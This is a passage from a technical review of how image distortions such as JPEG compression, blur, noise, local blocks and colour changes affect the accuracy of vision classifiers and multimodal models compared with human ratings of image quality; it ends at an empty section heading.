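Li and colleagues' Machine Preference Database avoids several of these problems. It starts from 1,000 natural photographs, AI-generated pictures, and screen content such as web pages and games. Li and colleagues applied all 30 distortion types to each original, choosing one of five strengths at random each time. This gives 30,000 distorted images, or about 200 for each combination of type and strength, compared with 25 in TID2013. They intended each strength level to look about equally bad for every distortion type.

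The database tests models on answering questions about an image, captioning it, detecting objects, outlining objects and retrieving a matching text label, but not on ImageNet classification. Fifteen large multimodal models, which take images and text together, did the question answering and captioning. Fifteen specialised vision models, five per task, did the rest. Each model processed the original and distorted versions of an image, and the score is a form of consistency that measures how closely the two outputs agree. The total runs from 0 to 5, with one point each for yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions, open questions and captions, and one point for the three specialised tasks together.

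Li and colleagues liken the multiple-choice questions to classification, but even this part works differently from top-1 accuracy. The model assigns a value to each of the four options, and the score is the cosine similarity between the values $p$ for the original and $p'$ for the distorted image:

$$S = \frac{p\cdot p'}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert p'\rVert}$$

Suppose the values are 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01 for the original image and 0.48, 0.50, 0.01 and 0.01 for the distorted version. The model's prediction has changed, so its consistency for that image would be zero, but the raw score is still above 0.99.

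The table gives the scores for some of the distortion types, and the last row is the average over all 30.

| Distortion type | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens blur | 2.86 | 2.36 | 1.69 |
| Gaussian blur | 3.42 | 3.11 | 2.81 |
| White noise | 3.06 | 2.67 | 2.11 |
| JPEG compression | 2.88 | 2.45 | 2.40 |
| WebP compression | 3.05 | 3.05 | 2.92 |
| Small random pixel shifts | 3.47 | 2.80 | 2.06 |
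| Two blocks swapped | 3.16 | 2.96 | 2.73 |
| Block repeated | 3.61 | 3.43 | 3.23 |
| Saturation change (HSV) | 2.99 | 2.93 | 2.95 |
| Saturation change (Lab) | 4.50 | 3.48 | 3.31 |
| Overall brightening | 3.61 | 3.37 | 3.06 |
| All 30 types | 3.30 | 2.97 | 2.65 |

(HSV and Lab are two ways of encoding colour. HSV separates hue, saturation and brightness, while Lab separates lightness from two colour axes.)

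The type of distortion affects the score more than its level does. Going from the mildest to the heaviest level lowers the average score by 0.65, while the best and worst types differ by 1.12 at level 3 alone. The heaviest Lab saturation change scores higher than the mildest version of 16 other types.

Differences within a distortion family can be just as large. At level 5, lens blur and Gaussian blur are 1.13 points apart. Lens blur averages over a disc, whereas Gaussian blur weights nearby pixels more heavily. A result for "blur" may therefore hold for only one kind.

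Which distortions do the most harm also depends on the quality level, because some types change rank as the images get worse. Small random pixel shifts have the 8th highest score of 30 types at level 1 and the 29th highest at level 5. HSV saturation change rises from 26th to 8th, because its score hardly changes while nearly all the others fall.

The ranking of compression, noise and blur by harm also changes. Dodge and Karam found classifiers resilient to compression but susceptible to noise and blur, partly because of the ranges they chose. When levels are set by appearance, scores are lower with JPEG than with Gaussian blur at all five levels, and lower than with white noise at the first three. The tasks differ, and JPEG may harm small text on a web page in ways that it doesn't harm a photograph of a dog. Still, compression seems to have looked less harmful partly because, over the ranges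 tested in 2016, people notice it before it affects networks much, and this may not hold for other tasks.

### How well the levels match in appearance

These comparisons depend on whether different distortions at the same level look equally bad. Li and colleagues write that they controlled the strengths of the distortions to align the degradation people perceive. Their appendix shows examples of every type at every level and describes them as similar in visual quality, but it reports no rating study of the alignment. The paper uses its human ratings of 500 images only to compare agreement among people with agreement among models, and doesn't break those ratings down by type and level.

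A few of the scores suggest that the match is imperfect. The score for Lab saturation change drops from 4.50 to 3.67 between the first two levels, a much bigger drop than for any other type. Its first level may be too faint to compare with the others. The scores for HSV saturation change and colour shift stay almost flat across all five levels. Either the models are insensitive to the strength of these distortions, or the levels look more alike than intended.

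Misalignment would have to be severe to explain all of these differences, though. The average type loses about 0.16 points per level, so the spread of 1.12 points at level 3 equals the loss over about seven levels. The mildest lens blur scores 2.86 and the heaviest Gaussian blur scores 2.81, so appearance alone could account for these scores only if the two looked about equally bad. Scores within each combination of type and level have standard deviations of roughly 0.2 to 0.4, so with about 200 images, the sampling error of an average is only two or three hundredths of a point.

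Li and colleagues also chose stronger distortions than earlier databases because they expected machines to miss changes that people notice. They describe their lowest level, level 1, as comparable to level 4 in KADID-10k. Their results therefore apply mostly to images that look clearly damaged.

It is less clear how far these results apply to convolutional classifiers. The specialised vision models, several of them convolutional, account for only one fifth of the total score. Scores on different tasks are also only loosely related. Across images, multiple-choice scores have a rank correlation of 0.44 with detection and 0.35 with retrieval. The average correlation between two models is 0.62, compared with 0.76 between two people, and an average over 30 models can hide a network that is unusually sensitive to one distortion type. The differences between types are large enough that type probably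 also matters for classifiers at the same perceived quality, but the ranking of types may not be the same.

### Blocks and saturation in the two studies

The rankings conflict. Feng and Cai singled out local blocks and saturation changes as the two most harmful types, but both score well in the Machine Preference Database. Its four block distortions average 3.01 at level 5, compared with 2.65 overall, and Lab saturation change has the highest score of all.

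Much of the conflict probably comes from distortions that share a name but do different things to the image. TID2013's block distortion scatters patches of uniform colour over the picture. The Machine Preference Database has four block distortions, which swap blocks, replace them with random pixels, fill them with the surrounding colours or repeat them. Of these, repeated and filled-in blocks score highest and swapped blocks lowest. Li and colleagues describe swapping as much more harmful than the other three, although people can hardly tell the four apart. The contrast in their results is smaller, since blocks of random pixels score only about 0.1 higher than swapped ones.

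The saturation changes differ even more. Ponomarenko and colleagues multiplied the colour components of each image by a factor, and a factor below 1 makes the picture greyer. They sometimes needed a negative factor to reach the lowest PSNR values, so some of the images labelled "change of color saturation" have inverted colours. These may be the images in the low tail, although the density plots can't confirm it. Li's team multiplied saturation in two other colour encodings, and those two versions already differ by 1.5 points at level 1.

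Five distortion types that alter colour (diffusion, shift, quantisation and the two saturation changes) average 3.48 at level 1 and 3.01 at level 5, both above the overall figures. The type closest to pixelation, which shrinks the image and enlarges it again, falls to an average of 2.36 at level 5, below the overall figure. The appendix by Li and colleagues concludes that machines tolerate pixelation and block distortion but cope worse with greyscale and colour changes. The averages by type support this only for block distortion. They deserve more weight because they cover 30,000 images, while the appendix bases its conclusion on two dozen examples of high-scoring and low-scoring images.

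The harm from noise also depends on the task. *Embodied Image Quality Assessment for Robotic Intelligence* (2024) describes a robot arm that picked up objects using distorted camera images. Its error was the distance between its result and a human expert's. Noise and blocking affected the robot only slightly but made the images look much worse to people. In the Machine Preference Database, however, white noise at level 5 is among the three most harmful distortions. Reaching for an object may require only its rough position, which remains visible through a good deal of noise, while answering a question about a small detail requires seeing that detail, which noise can hide.

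The location of a distortion matters as well as its type. When Wang and colleagues distorted the main object and the background separately, performance fell quickly with more distortion of the object but only gradually with more distortion of the background. A viewer might mark an image down for a distorted patch whether or not it covers the object to be classified.

That database uses ImageNet classification with true classes, but its strength levels aren't matched by appearance. *ML-CLIPSim* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2026) matches pairs of distorted images by PSNR, which equalises pixel error, but their perceived quality can still differ. A direct test for classifiers would collect human ratings of distorted ImageNet photographs on one common scale, then compare accuracy across distortion types among images with equal ratings, but none of these studies does this.

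## Why can accuracy fall while perceived quality rises?

The claim that accuracy falls as perceived quality rises can refer to one distortion type, a mixed collection or a single image. Within one type, it would mean that a network is right less often on, say, mildly blurred photographs than on heavily blurred ones, and there is little evidence of this. In a mixed collection, it means that the network is less accurate on average on the better-rated images, whatever distortions they contain. This can easily happen when the mix of distortion types changes with perceived quality. For a single image, it means that the network mislabels the better-looking version and gets the worse-looking one right, which is common.

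### Within one distortion type

Yang, Amer and Jiang (2021), in *Compression Helps Deep Learning in Image Classification*, compressed all of ImageNet's validation images at one JPEG quality setting at a time, from 100 down to 10 in steps of ten. The accuracy of two convolutional networks, Inception V3 and ResNet-50 V2, fell as the setting was lowered. Paul, Drolia and colleagues (2021), in *AQuA*, found that accuracy also fell as each type of distortion they tested grew stronger. It fell almost linearly under slight motion or defocus blur, but brightening did little harm until the brightness factor passed 1.25.

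Accuracy still rises with image quality when the classifier is trained on compressed images. *End-to-End Optimization of JPEG-Based Deep Learning Process for Image Classification* (2023) found this after adapting the classifier to standard JPEG images from three datasets, including ImageNet.

These experiments varied distortion strength but did not collect quality ratings. This hardly matters for most distortion types, because ratings usually fall as strength rises. Contrast is the most likely exception, because a network isn't necessarily more accurate on the raised-contrast images that observers in TID2013 preferred.

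### How a mixture can reverse the trend

Let $a_t(q)$ be a network's accuracy on images with distortion type $t$ and perceived quality $q$, and let $p(t\mid q)$ be the share of images at that quality that have type $t$. Overall accuracy at quality $q$ is the weighted average

$$A(q)=\sum_t p(t\mid q)\,a_t(q)$$

If the mix of types is the same at every quality, the weights are constant. The overall curve then rises whenever every $a_t$ rises. If the mix changes, the slope has two parts:

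$$A'(q)=\sum_t p(t\mid q)\,a_t'(q)+\sum_t p'(t\mid q)\,a_t(q)$$

The left-hand sum is the improvement within distortion types. The right-hand sum is the effect of the changing mix of types, and it is negative when harmful types make up a larger share of the better-looking images than of the worse-looking ones. If this negative effect outweighs the improvement within types, overall accuracy falls.

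Here is an invented example with two types, noise that does little harm and blocks that do a lot.

| | Quality 0.3 | Quality 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images with noise | 90% | 20% |
| Accuracy on noise | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Share of images with blocks | 10% | 80% |
| Accuracy on blocks | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.75 | 0.576 |

The overall figures are

$$0.9(0.80)+0.1(0.30)=0.75$$

$$0.2(0.88)+0.8(0.50)=0.576$$

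Accuracy improves by 8 points on noise and 20 points on blocks, yet overall accuracy drops by 17.4 points. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. With the original 90–10 mix at both qualities, overall accuracy would have risen to 0.842. A smaller change in the mix would still have lowered it, because at quality 0.6 overall accuracy is below 0.75 once blocks make up more than about 34% of the images.

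The mix of distortion types can vary with perceived quality even when a test set has equal numbers of images per type. It must do so in the TID2013 plots by Feng and Cai, because the harmless types covered a wider range of quality than the harmful ones. Differences between scenes can also make accuracy fall as perceived quality rises, if the scenes that are easiest to classify happen to get low ratings.

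Whether improving the images raises or lowers accuracy depends on how someone improves them. In the invented example, reducing the noise raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.88, even though the overall curve falls. Replacing the noisy camera with one whose images look better but contain block artifacts also changes the distortion type, and accuracy drops from 0.80 to 0.50.

### Appearance and evidence

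The example works only because noise and blocks reduce accuracy by different amounts at the same perceived quality. This can happen because raters judge appearance, while a classifier needs information that distinguishes its classes. On KonIQ, a database of rated photographs, *Lost in Read-out* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.60 between human scores and sharpness, and −0.02 between human scores and colourfulness. Sharp leaves behind a bird may raise the rating without helping to identify the species, and a colour change that people barely mind could remove the marking that identifies it.

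A classifier can also mislabel an image that has lost little quality. In one of Paul and colleagues' examples, ResNet-101 correctly classified the original photograph but mislabelled a version with very slight motion blur, giving the wrong class a probability of 41.6%.

Distortion can't add evidence about the class, however. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, prove this for two classes. If the classes have overall probabilities $P_1$ and $P_2$, and $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$ are the probabilities of image $x$ within each class, the lowest error any classifier can achieve is

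$$\varepsilon(X)=\frac12-\frac12\sum_x\left|P_1p_1(x)-P_2p_2(x)\right|$$

Each term in the sum measures how strongly image $x$ favours one class over the other. A distortion can turn different originals into the same distorted image. If those originals favour different classes, their terms partly cancel, so the sum shrinks and the lowest possible error rises. If they all favour the same class, the lowest possible error stays the same, even though the distortion loses information. For example, blurring an irrelevant background could make an image look worse without raising this error.

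So when a network does better on the worse version of an image, it must have been making poor use of the better one. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, show how limited training data can cause this. They study two classes whose examples scatter around two centres in $d$ dimensions. The classifier estimates each centre from $N$ training examples and assigns a new example to the nearer one. With separation $S$ between the classes, its error is approximately

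$$Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt S}{\sqrt{1+\left(1+\frac{d}{2S}\right)\frac1N+\frac{d}{4SN^2}}}\right)$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. Every extra dimension makes the centres harder to estimate. Discarding dimensions that don't distinguish the classes leaves $S$ unchanged and lowers the error. With $S=9$ and $N=10$, cutting 10,000 dimensions to 1,000 reduces the error from about 35% to 13%. With unlimited training data, the error is about 0.1% in both cases.

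The discarded dimensions could include detail that people like to see, but the proof shows only that some helpful processing exists, not that JPEG or blur helps. The classifier in the proof also learns from the processed examples, whereas most experiments on distorted images use a fixed network. For a fixed network, Turgeman and Tirer offer the simpler explanation that processing should help if it makes the test images more like the training images.

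### Choosing a JPEG setting for each image

Yang and colleagues provide the clearest single-image reversals. ImageNet validation image 651 shows a brambling, a kind of finch. On the original, Inception V3 gave the correct class a probability of 37% and ranked it second, behind junco. On a JPEG version compressed at quality 10, it ranked brambling first, with 72%. JPEG splits small blocks of an image into coarse and fine patterns and rounds the strength of each. In this image, the rounding seems to have removed more of the background than of the bird, because the network's early response maps showed a cleaner background and stronger contrast around the bird. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with only two images, so it may not explain most reversals.

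They then made ten JPEG copies of each ImageNet validation image, at quality settings from 100 to 10, and tested two ways of using the original and its copies.

| Input | Inception V3, top-1 (%) | ResNet-50 V2, top-1 (%) | Use of true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 77.6 | 75.6 | Training only |
| Best of the 11 versions | 83.4 | 81.0 | Needed to choose each version |
| All 11 versions combined | 78.0 | 76.0 | Training only |

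For each image, the selector picks the version on which the network ranks the true class highest. This corrected 26% of Inception V3's original mistakes and 22% of ResNet-50 V2's, so it is common for some level of compression to correct a misclassified image. But because the selection uses the true class, it can't do worse than the original. An image near the boundary between two classes may change label several times as compression increases, and the selector keeps only the changes that help. At any one setting below the original quality, average accuracy falls, so more labels must change from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

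The selector chose quality 10 more often than any other setting, but Yang and colleagues broke ties in favour of the lowest quality. Many of these choices may mean only that the heavily compressed version did as well as the original, not better.

Without the true label, the gain shrinks to about 0.4 points. To test this, Yang and colleagues fed all 11 versions through identical copies of the network, joined the outputs and retrained the last few layers. The original is still one of the inputs, so the result doesn't quite show that lower-quality images are classified more accurately than higher-quality ones. Some of the gain may also come from the extra training.

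Preserving accuracy is much easier than raising it. Another of their selectors keeps the most compressed version that gets the same label as the original, so top-1 accuracy doesn't change while the files shrink by a factor of 8.8. *Deep Selector-JPEG* (2023) trains a separate network to choose the setting and also maintains the original accuracy at higher compression. *Deep Layers Beware* likewise reports that JPEG saves storage and preserves accuracy, but finds no advantage in robustness to noise.

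Adapting the compression to the classifier can produce larger gains. JPEG's quantisation table sets how coarsely the encoder rounds each pattern. *Optimizing JPEG Quantization for Classification Networks* (2020) searched for better tables and raised ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy by 1–2% at the same compression rate. This shows that accuracy depends on which information the encoder discards as well as how much. It doesn't show that compressed images are classified more accurately than the originals, because the comparison is with standard JPEG.

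In *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning*, Salamah, Zheng and colleagues (2024) put a trainable JPEG step in front of the network and trained the two together. Accuracy rose on various datasets, by as much as 20.9% on some that require fine distinctions between similar classes. The method needs true labels during training but not to process a new image. The 20.9% figure includes the effect of training the network along with the compression, so it is weak evidence of how compressing the inputs of an existing classifier would affect accuracy.

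*On the Impact of Perceptual Compression on Deep Learning* (Friedland, Jia and colleagues) reports a more modest benefit from ordinary compression. At the right quality level, compression speeds up training considerably and maintains or sometimes improves accuracy. On present evidence, mild compression is often harmless and occasionally helpful, but it does not generally raise accuracy.

### When enhancement doesn't help

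If some distortions leave intact the evidence a network uses to classify an image, removing them may make the image look better to people without helping the network. *Does Haze Removal Help CNN-based Image Classification?* (2018) tested existing dehazing methods on synthetic and real hazy images. The methods improved classification only slightly and sometimes made it worse. *Effects of Image Degradations to CNN-based Image Classification* (Pei, Huang and colleagues, 2018) extended the question to underwater, motion-blurred and fish-eye images. According to Wang and colleagues, the 2018 experiments showed that traditional restoration had limited value and accuracy dropped substantially when the training and test distortions differed.

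The theorem by Liu and colleagues applies here too, because restoration starts from the distorted image and can't recover evidence the distortion removed. Restoration may still improve a fixed network's accuracy if it makes the image look more like the network's training data. But texture invented during restoration could make the image look natural while leading the network to choose the wrong class.

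Liu and colleagues also study restoration for a fixed classifier. They limit how far the restored images may differ from the originals, and how far their overall statistics may differ from those of natural images. Loosening either limit never raises the lowest achievable classification error. They call this a trade-off, but the error may also stay the same, so the result doesn't prove that making restored images look more natural always lowers accuracy.

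*Task-Oriented Lossy Compression with Data, Perception, and Classification Constraints* (2024) found that improving perceptual quality in learned compression can reduce classification accuracy. In its experiments on two sets of digit images, MNIST and SVHN, giving up a little pixel accuracy or perceptual quality greatly improved classification. But the trade-off between perceptual quality and classification appeared only among results with the same pixel error. The experiments used perceptual quality as a training objective and included no human ratings, and digits are a much simpler task than ImageNet.

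### Camera settings chosen for the classifier

The largest gains that don't need the true label come from changing camera settings. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) photographed each scene at 27 combinations of light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. Their method, Lens, runs the classifier on every photograph and keeps the one where the classifier gives its top class the highest probability. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) explains that one of the two test sets contains photographs of images on a monitor and the other photographs of prints. The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50, which scores 86.0% on the source images.

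| Camera setting | Monitor (%) | Prints (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 32.1 | 17.6 |
| Average over the 27 manual settings | 50.4 | 12.0 |
| Highest model confidence (Lens) | 78.6 | 43.3 |
| Best setting for each image, using the true label | 92.4 | 63.1 |

The benefit held across the 12 models tested. On average, Lens raised accuracy from 59.8% to 85.6% on the monitor photographs and from 34.2% to 59.8% on the prints. The largest model gained least on the monitor set, rising from 84.3% to 93.1%. These gains are far bigger than the 0.4 points from combining JPEG versions, probably because ImageNet's originals are already close to what the networks trained on, whereas automatic exposure often produced photographs that they classified poorly.

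Baek and colleagues' experiment is strong evidence for choosing camera settings to suit the model, but weaker evidence that doing so lowers perceived quality. They show photographs taken with the settings Lens chose under three lighting conditions, which people may find too dark or too bright to see well. With these settings, a ResNet-50 trained with extra augmentation got 63.9–66.5% right, compared with 20–48.6% under automatic exposure or settings meant for human viewers. But Baek and colleagues judged the photographs' appearance from examples and collected no ratings. Automatic exposure is also designed for human viewers, but it can misjudge a scene, especially a bright monitor in a dark room, which might explain why the average manual setting beat it on the monitor but not on the prints.

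### The same effect in multimodal models

Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, report that models can also answer questions about images better when the images are degraded. They added noise, two kinds of blur, snow or fog and tested three models. LLaVA-1.5's score on MathVista, a set of math problems with pictures, rose from 23.3% by 1.08 points on average. LLaVA-1.6 gained 0.35 points on average on ScienceQA's image questions. Its largest gain was 4.2 points, on MathVista with fog, but motion blur lowered its score on the same test by 1.3 points.

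Most of these gains are small enough to be due to chance, and the main results have no error bars. MathVista's commonly used test subset has 1,000 questions, so a score of 23% would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. The effect also depends on the model and task. All three models got worse at reading text in images. Qwen-2.5-VL, the most accurate of the three on MathVista at 61.6%, did not improve on any benchmark and matched its original score only once, with fog.

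Xing and colleagues suggest that degradation may suppress irrelevant detail, much as Yang and colleagues propose for JPEG compression. On ScienceQA, LLaVA-1.5's attention generally became more concentrated as image quality fell. But more concentrated attention doesn't necessarily lead to a better answer, and the evidence that attention moved to the right places comes from selected examples.

Their tests of restored images are harder to trust because some scores look more like an evaluation fault than an effect of image quality. LLaVA-1.5 scored exactly 31.0 on MMMU, a set of college exam questions, with images restored from each of the five distortions. Qwen scored 0.00 on ScienceQA's image questions after every restoration.

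A model may not always receive the distortion that people see. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) found that shrinking an image to a model's fixed input size, 336 or 224 pixels, removes most of the blur or noise added to the full-size version. This could explain why some visible distortions barely change the model's answers, but not why any would improve them. Severe loss of detail still lowers accuracy, as in *VisualDeltas* (2026), where cutting the resolution to a tenth made a larger Qwen-2.5-VL model less accurate on all five tasks, from reading tables to solving mathematical problems.

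## Which block artefacts mislead a classifier, and why?

The term "block artefact" covers two kinds of damage. Heavy JPEG compression leaves a grid of 8-by-8-pixel tiles over the whole picture. Local block distortions replace, remove, copy or move a few larger patches and leave the other pixels unchanged. Classifiers tolerate the JPEG grid over most of the encoder's quality range, but the harm from local blocks depends heavily on what they cover.

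### How JPEG makes blocks

A JPEG encoder separates brightness from colour, usually stores colour at half the resolution, and cuts each channel into tiles of 8 by 8 pixels. It then applies a discrete cosine transform to each tile, which rewrites the 64 pixel values $f(x,y)$ as the strengths $F(u,v)$ of 64 wave patterns:

$$F(u,v)=\tfrac14\,C(u)\,C(v)\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7}f(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

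Here $C(0)=1/\sqrt2$ and every other $C$ is 1. $F(0,0)$ is eight times the tile's average brightness, measured relative to mid-grey. Larger $u$ and $v$ correspond to finer patterns.

Most of the loss comes in the next step, quantisation. The encoder divides each strength by a step size $Q(u,v)$ and rounds to a whole number, so the decoder can recover only

$$\hat F(u,v)=Q(u,v)\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{F(u,v)}{Q(u,v)}\right)$$

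The steps are generally larger for finer patterns, where people notice errors less, and they all grow as the quality setting falls. In libjpeg, a widely used encoder, the step for $F(0,0)$ is 16 at quality 50 and 80 at quality 10. The possible values for a tile's average brightness are therefore 2 grey levels apart at quality 50 and 10 apart at quality 10.

At quality 10, a smooth stretch of sky that brightens from left to right by one grey level per pixel turns into a staircase. The coarsest horizontal pattern in each tile has a strength of about 18, but its rounding step is 55, so the encoder rounds it to zero and the tile becomes flat. Neighbouring tiles should differ by 8 levels, but the available values are 10 apart, so four out of five tile borders jump by 10 levels and the fifth doesn't jump at all. At quality 50, the gradient stays largely intact.

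Heavy compression thus removes detail inside the tiles and adds straight edges between them. Compressing the image again at the same setting changes little, because the strengths are already multiples of the step sizes. This fits *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025), where ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet depended mainly on the quality setting and stayed fairly stable over repeated compression.

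### Why classifiers tolerate most settings

The encoder discards the finest patterns first, and most ImageNet classes don't depend on them. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) smoothed away fine detail with a filter that preserves strong edges, and a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy. Networks probably also tolerate light compression because they see it during training. In *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning*, Ehrlich, Davis and colleagues (2020) note that ImageNet's own photographs are often JPEGs of reasonable quality.

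The tolerance can disappear when the task depends on fine detail. Ehrlich and colleagues also tested two detectors of computer-generated images, both nearly 100% accurate on clean images. One classifies small patches and takes a majority vote. Its patch accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing, even at quality 90. The other was as accurate at quality 50 as on clean images.

Losing fine detail can also change an object's label if the network was already unsure. In an example from *DeepN-JPEG* (2018), removing the six highest-frequency components changed the prediction from "junco" to "robin". The network had given "junco" a probability of only 19% and "robin" 16%, so a small change was enough.

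The quality setting at which accuracy collapses also depends on whether compression comes before or after resizing. Ehrlich and colleagues compressed each image before resizing and cropping it for the network. If a photograph 375 pixels high shrinks to 256, its 8-pixel tiles shrink to about 5.5 pixels and some of the damage averages out. Compressing the resized image instead would do more harm at the same setting.

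### Compression and retraining across tasks

Poyser, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon (2020), in *On the Impact of Lossy Image and Video Compression on the Performance*, tested trained networks on five tasks. Four of the tasks used still images compressed at JPEG qualities from 95 down to 5, and none of these four was plain image classification. The last column of the table shows the results after retraining on images compressed at quality 5.

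| Task and measure | 95 | 50 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 5, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes, share of pixels labelled correctly | 0.911 | 0.904 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.782 | 0.879 |
| Street scenes, mean overlap per class | 0.454 | 0.438 | 0.338 | 0.304 | 0.265 | 0.374 |
| Object detection, mean average precision | 0.703 | 0.666 | 0.545 | 0.442 | 0.187 | 0.559 |
| Human pose, mean average precision | 0.711 | 0.655 | 0.413 | 0.323 | 0.098 | 0.454 |
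| Depth, error (lower is better) | 0.0588 | 0.0587 | 0.0599 | 0.0617 | 0.0749 | 0.0599 |

Poyser and colleagues conclude that performance drops significantly below a quality of about 15. But they tested nothing between 50 and 15, and pose estimation had already lost 42% of its score at 15, so the steep drop may begin well above 15. Depth estimation barely changed until quality fell to 10.

The paper describes the street-scene network as highly resilient, which is true of the share of pixels it labels correctly. But its overlap score, which counts every class equally, falls by 42% as quality drops from 95 to 5. Large areas such as road probably keep the pixel score high while accuracy on smaller objects falls.

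The object detector found fewer objects in heavily compressed images, and with lower confidence, but still correctly named those it found. Ehrlich and colleagues likewise found that missed objects made up most of the detection errors caused by JPEG. Unlike a detector, which can leave out an uncertain object, a classifier always outputs a class, so weaker evidence could lead it to output the wrong one.

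The fifth task, recognising human actions in video, is the closest to classification because one part of the network assigns single frames to one of 101 actions. Under H.264, a video format that also compresses in blocks, this part's accuracy fell from 78.9% at the lightest setting to 74.6% at the second heaviest and 44.2% at the heaviest. Retraining raised its accuracy at the heaviest setting to 62.5%. But retraining made the part that analyses motion less accurate, with a drop from 39.0% to 9.3% at the second-heaviest setting.

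Retraining improved performance on all four still-image tasks at quality 5. The paper's abstract reports a recovery of "up to 78.4%", which matches the gain in pose estimation at quality 5 divided by the retrained score. That gain is 58% of the performance lost between quality 95 and quality 5. For object detection, retraining recovered 72% of the loss.

### Lost detail or unfamiliar artefacts

Janeiro, Frolov and colleagues (2023), in *Are Visual Recognition Models Robust to Image Compression?*, used fine-tuning to separate the effects of lost detail and unfamiliar artefacts on ImageNet classification. They tested a small Swin transformer on images compressed to 0.1 bits per pixel with BPG, a newer format than JPEG. Accuracy fell from 81% to 59.5%, and fine-tuning on images compressed the same way raised it to 73%. Fine-tuning on the original images for just as long didn't help, so extra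 training alone can't explain the gain.

Unfamiliarity therefore accounted for at least 13.5 of the 21.5 points lost. Missing information accounted for at most the other 8 in this network, because better training might have recovered more. BPG's artefacts differ from JPEG's and Swin isn't a convolutional network, but the Poyser results are consistent with this finding.

Ehrlich and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for convolutional classifiers without retraining them. They tested nine classifiers on ImageNet at JPEG qualities from 10 to 90 and found that accuracy fell steeply under heavy to moderate compression. They then added a separate network to clean up the compressed image before classification. They trained their own version of this corrector to make the unchanged classifier's output for the corrected image closely match its output for the original, which requires no class labels.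 With the best corrector, MobileNetV2 reached 64.6% accuracy at quality 10 and 68.6% at quality 20, compared with about 72% on the original images.

Missing evidence therefore did not cause the accuracy loss that correction reversed. Except for MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet, the nine classifiers gained more accuracy from fine-tuning than from the correctors trained this way. However, fine-tuning requires labelled images and lowers accuracy on uncompressed images.

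None of these experiments isolates the effect of the false edges at tile borders. Correction smooths the borders but also fills in plausible detail, and fine-tuning adapts the network to everything compression does. *FAIR* (2026) attributes one failure in detecting AI-generated images to the 8-by-8 grid. Its training method raised a detector's accuracy by 18.55% at quality 95 but lowered it at quality 50. The grid explanation is plausible, but the paper infers it from the accuracy curve and doesn't test it separately.

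Maps of which image regions influence the output add a little evidence. In the example that Ehrlich and colleagues examine in detail, the map still highlighted the right part of the compressed image, although its finer pattern had become much noisier. In their main text, they write more generally that JPEG "induces localization errors", which doesn't fit this example well.

### How TID2013 builds its local blocks

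TID2013 took its local block distortion from its predecessor, *TID2008*, in which Ponomarenko, Lukin and colleagues place squares of 32 by 32 pixels, each filled with one arbitrary colour, on a photograph of 512 by 384 pixels. The first distortion level has 16 squares whose colours differ only slightly from the average colour of the area they replace. The next three levels have 8, 4 and 2 squares, whose colours differ more from that average at each level.

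As the distortion level rises, the number of squares falls from 16 to 2, and the area they cover shrinks from 8.3% of the picture to 1.0%. The squares' colours keep the total pixel error roughly constant, whereas in most of the other distortion types it grows with each level. In the printed examples, the PSNR is 26.49 decibels with 16 squares and 25.90 with 2. These values imply a typical error inside the squares of about 42 grey levels with 16 squares and 127 with 2.

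TID2013 added a fifth level but kept the same principle, so a higher level doesn't necessarily look worse. In the earlier database, observers preferred images with two conspicuous squares to images with sixteen faint ones. Ponomarenko and colleagues suggest that viewers can't recover what a square hides, whatever its colour, so an image looks better when less of it is hidden.

Ponomarenko, Lukin and colleagues report in *Color Image Database for Evaluation of Image Quality Metrics* that the squares are placed randomly, but mainly in areas with important content. This may help explain the low similarity scores that Feng and Cai found for block images. However, their plot pools all the distortion levels, so it doesn't show which squares lower the scores most. The network should do worst on images with the faintest and most numerous squares if the main harm comes from hiding the object, but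 on those with a few glaring squares if it comes from false edges.

Non-eccentricity pattern noise, another distortion in the same database, also replaces patches of the image. The software copies fragments of 15 by 15 pixels over others a few pixels away until it reaches the required PSNR. Viewers can hardly find the copies, and this was one of the types that barely affected ResNet-152, so replacing patches is not enough to mislead a classifier. But these fragments are smaller than the squares and resemble what they cover, so they hide less of the object and add weaker edges.

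### Hidden parts and foreign patches

The simplest explanation for why local blocks cause errors is that they hide parts of the object. *PatchShuffle Regularization* (2017) tested this by placing black blocks of 3 by 3 pixels at random on MNIST's images of handwritten digits. Accuracy dropped quickly as the blocks covered more of the image. The digits are white on black, so a black block changes the image only where it covers part of a stroke. Hiding parts of an object is therefore enough to cause errors, at least when the object is made of thin lines.

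In photographs, the content of the covering patch matters too. *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (2023) compares two copies of a small ConvNeXt, one of them trained on images with patches from other images pasted in. Both reach 82.1% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, but the copy trained on mixed images does better on images with simulated occlusion. The same area is hidden from both, so some of the ordinary copy's errors must come from how it processes the covering patch.

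The paper's maps of influential regions suggest how foreign patches mislead the ordinary ConvNeXt. Importance spills over from the original image into the patches. A convolutional filter near a border combines pixels from both sides, and later layers spread the mixture further. The mixed training reduced this spillover. It didn't make vision transformers more robust to occlusion, probably because they were already better at keeping patches apart. The maps are illustrations, so the evidence for the accuracy difference is stronger than the evidence for this explanation of it.

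### Shuffled patches and small windows

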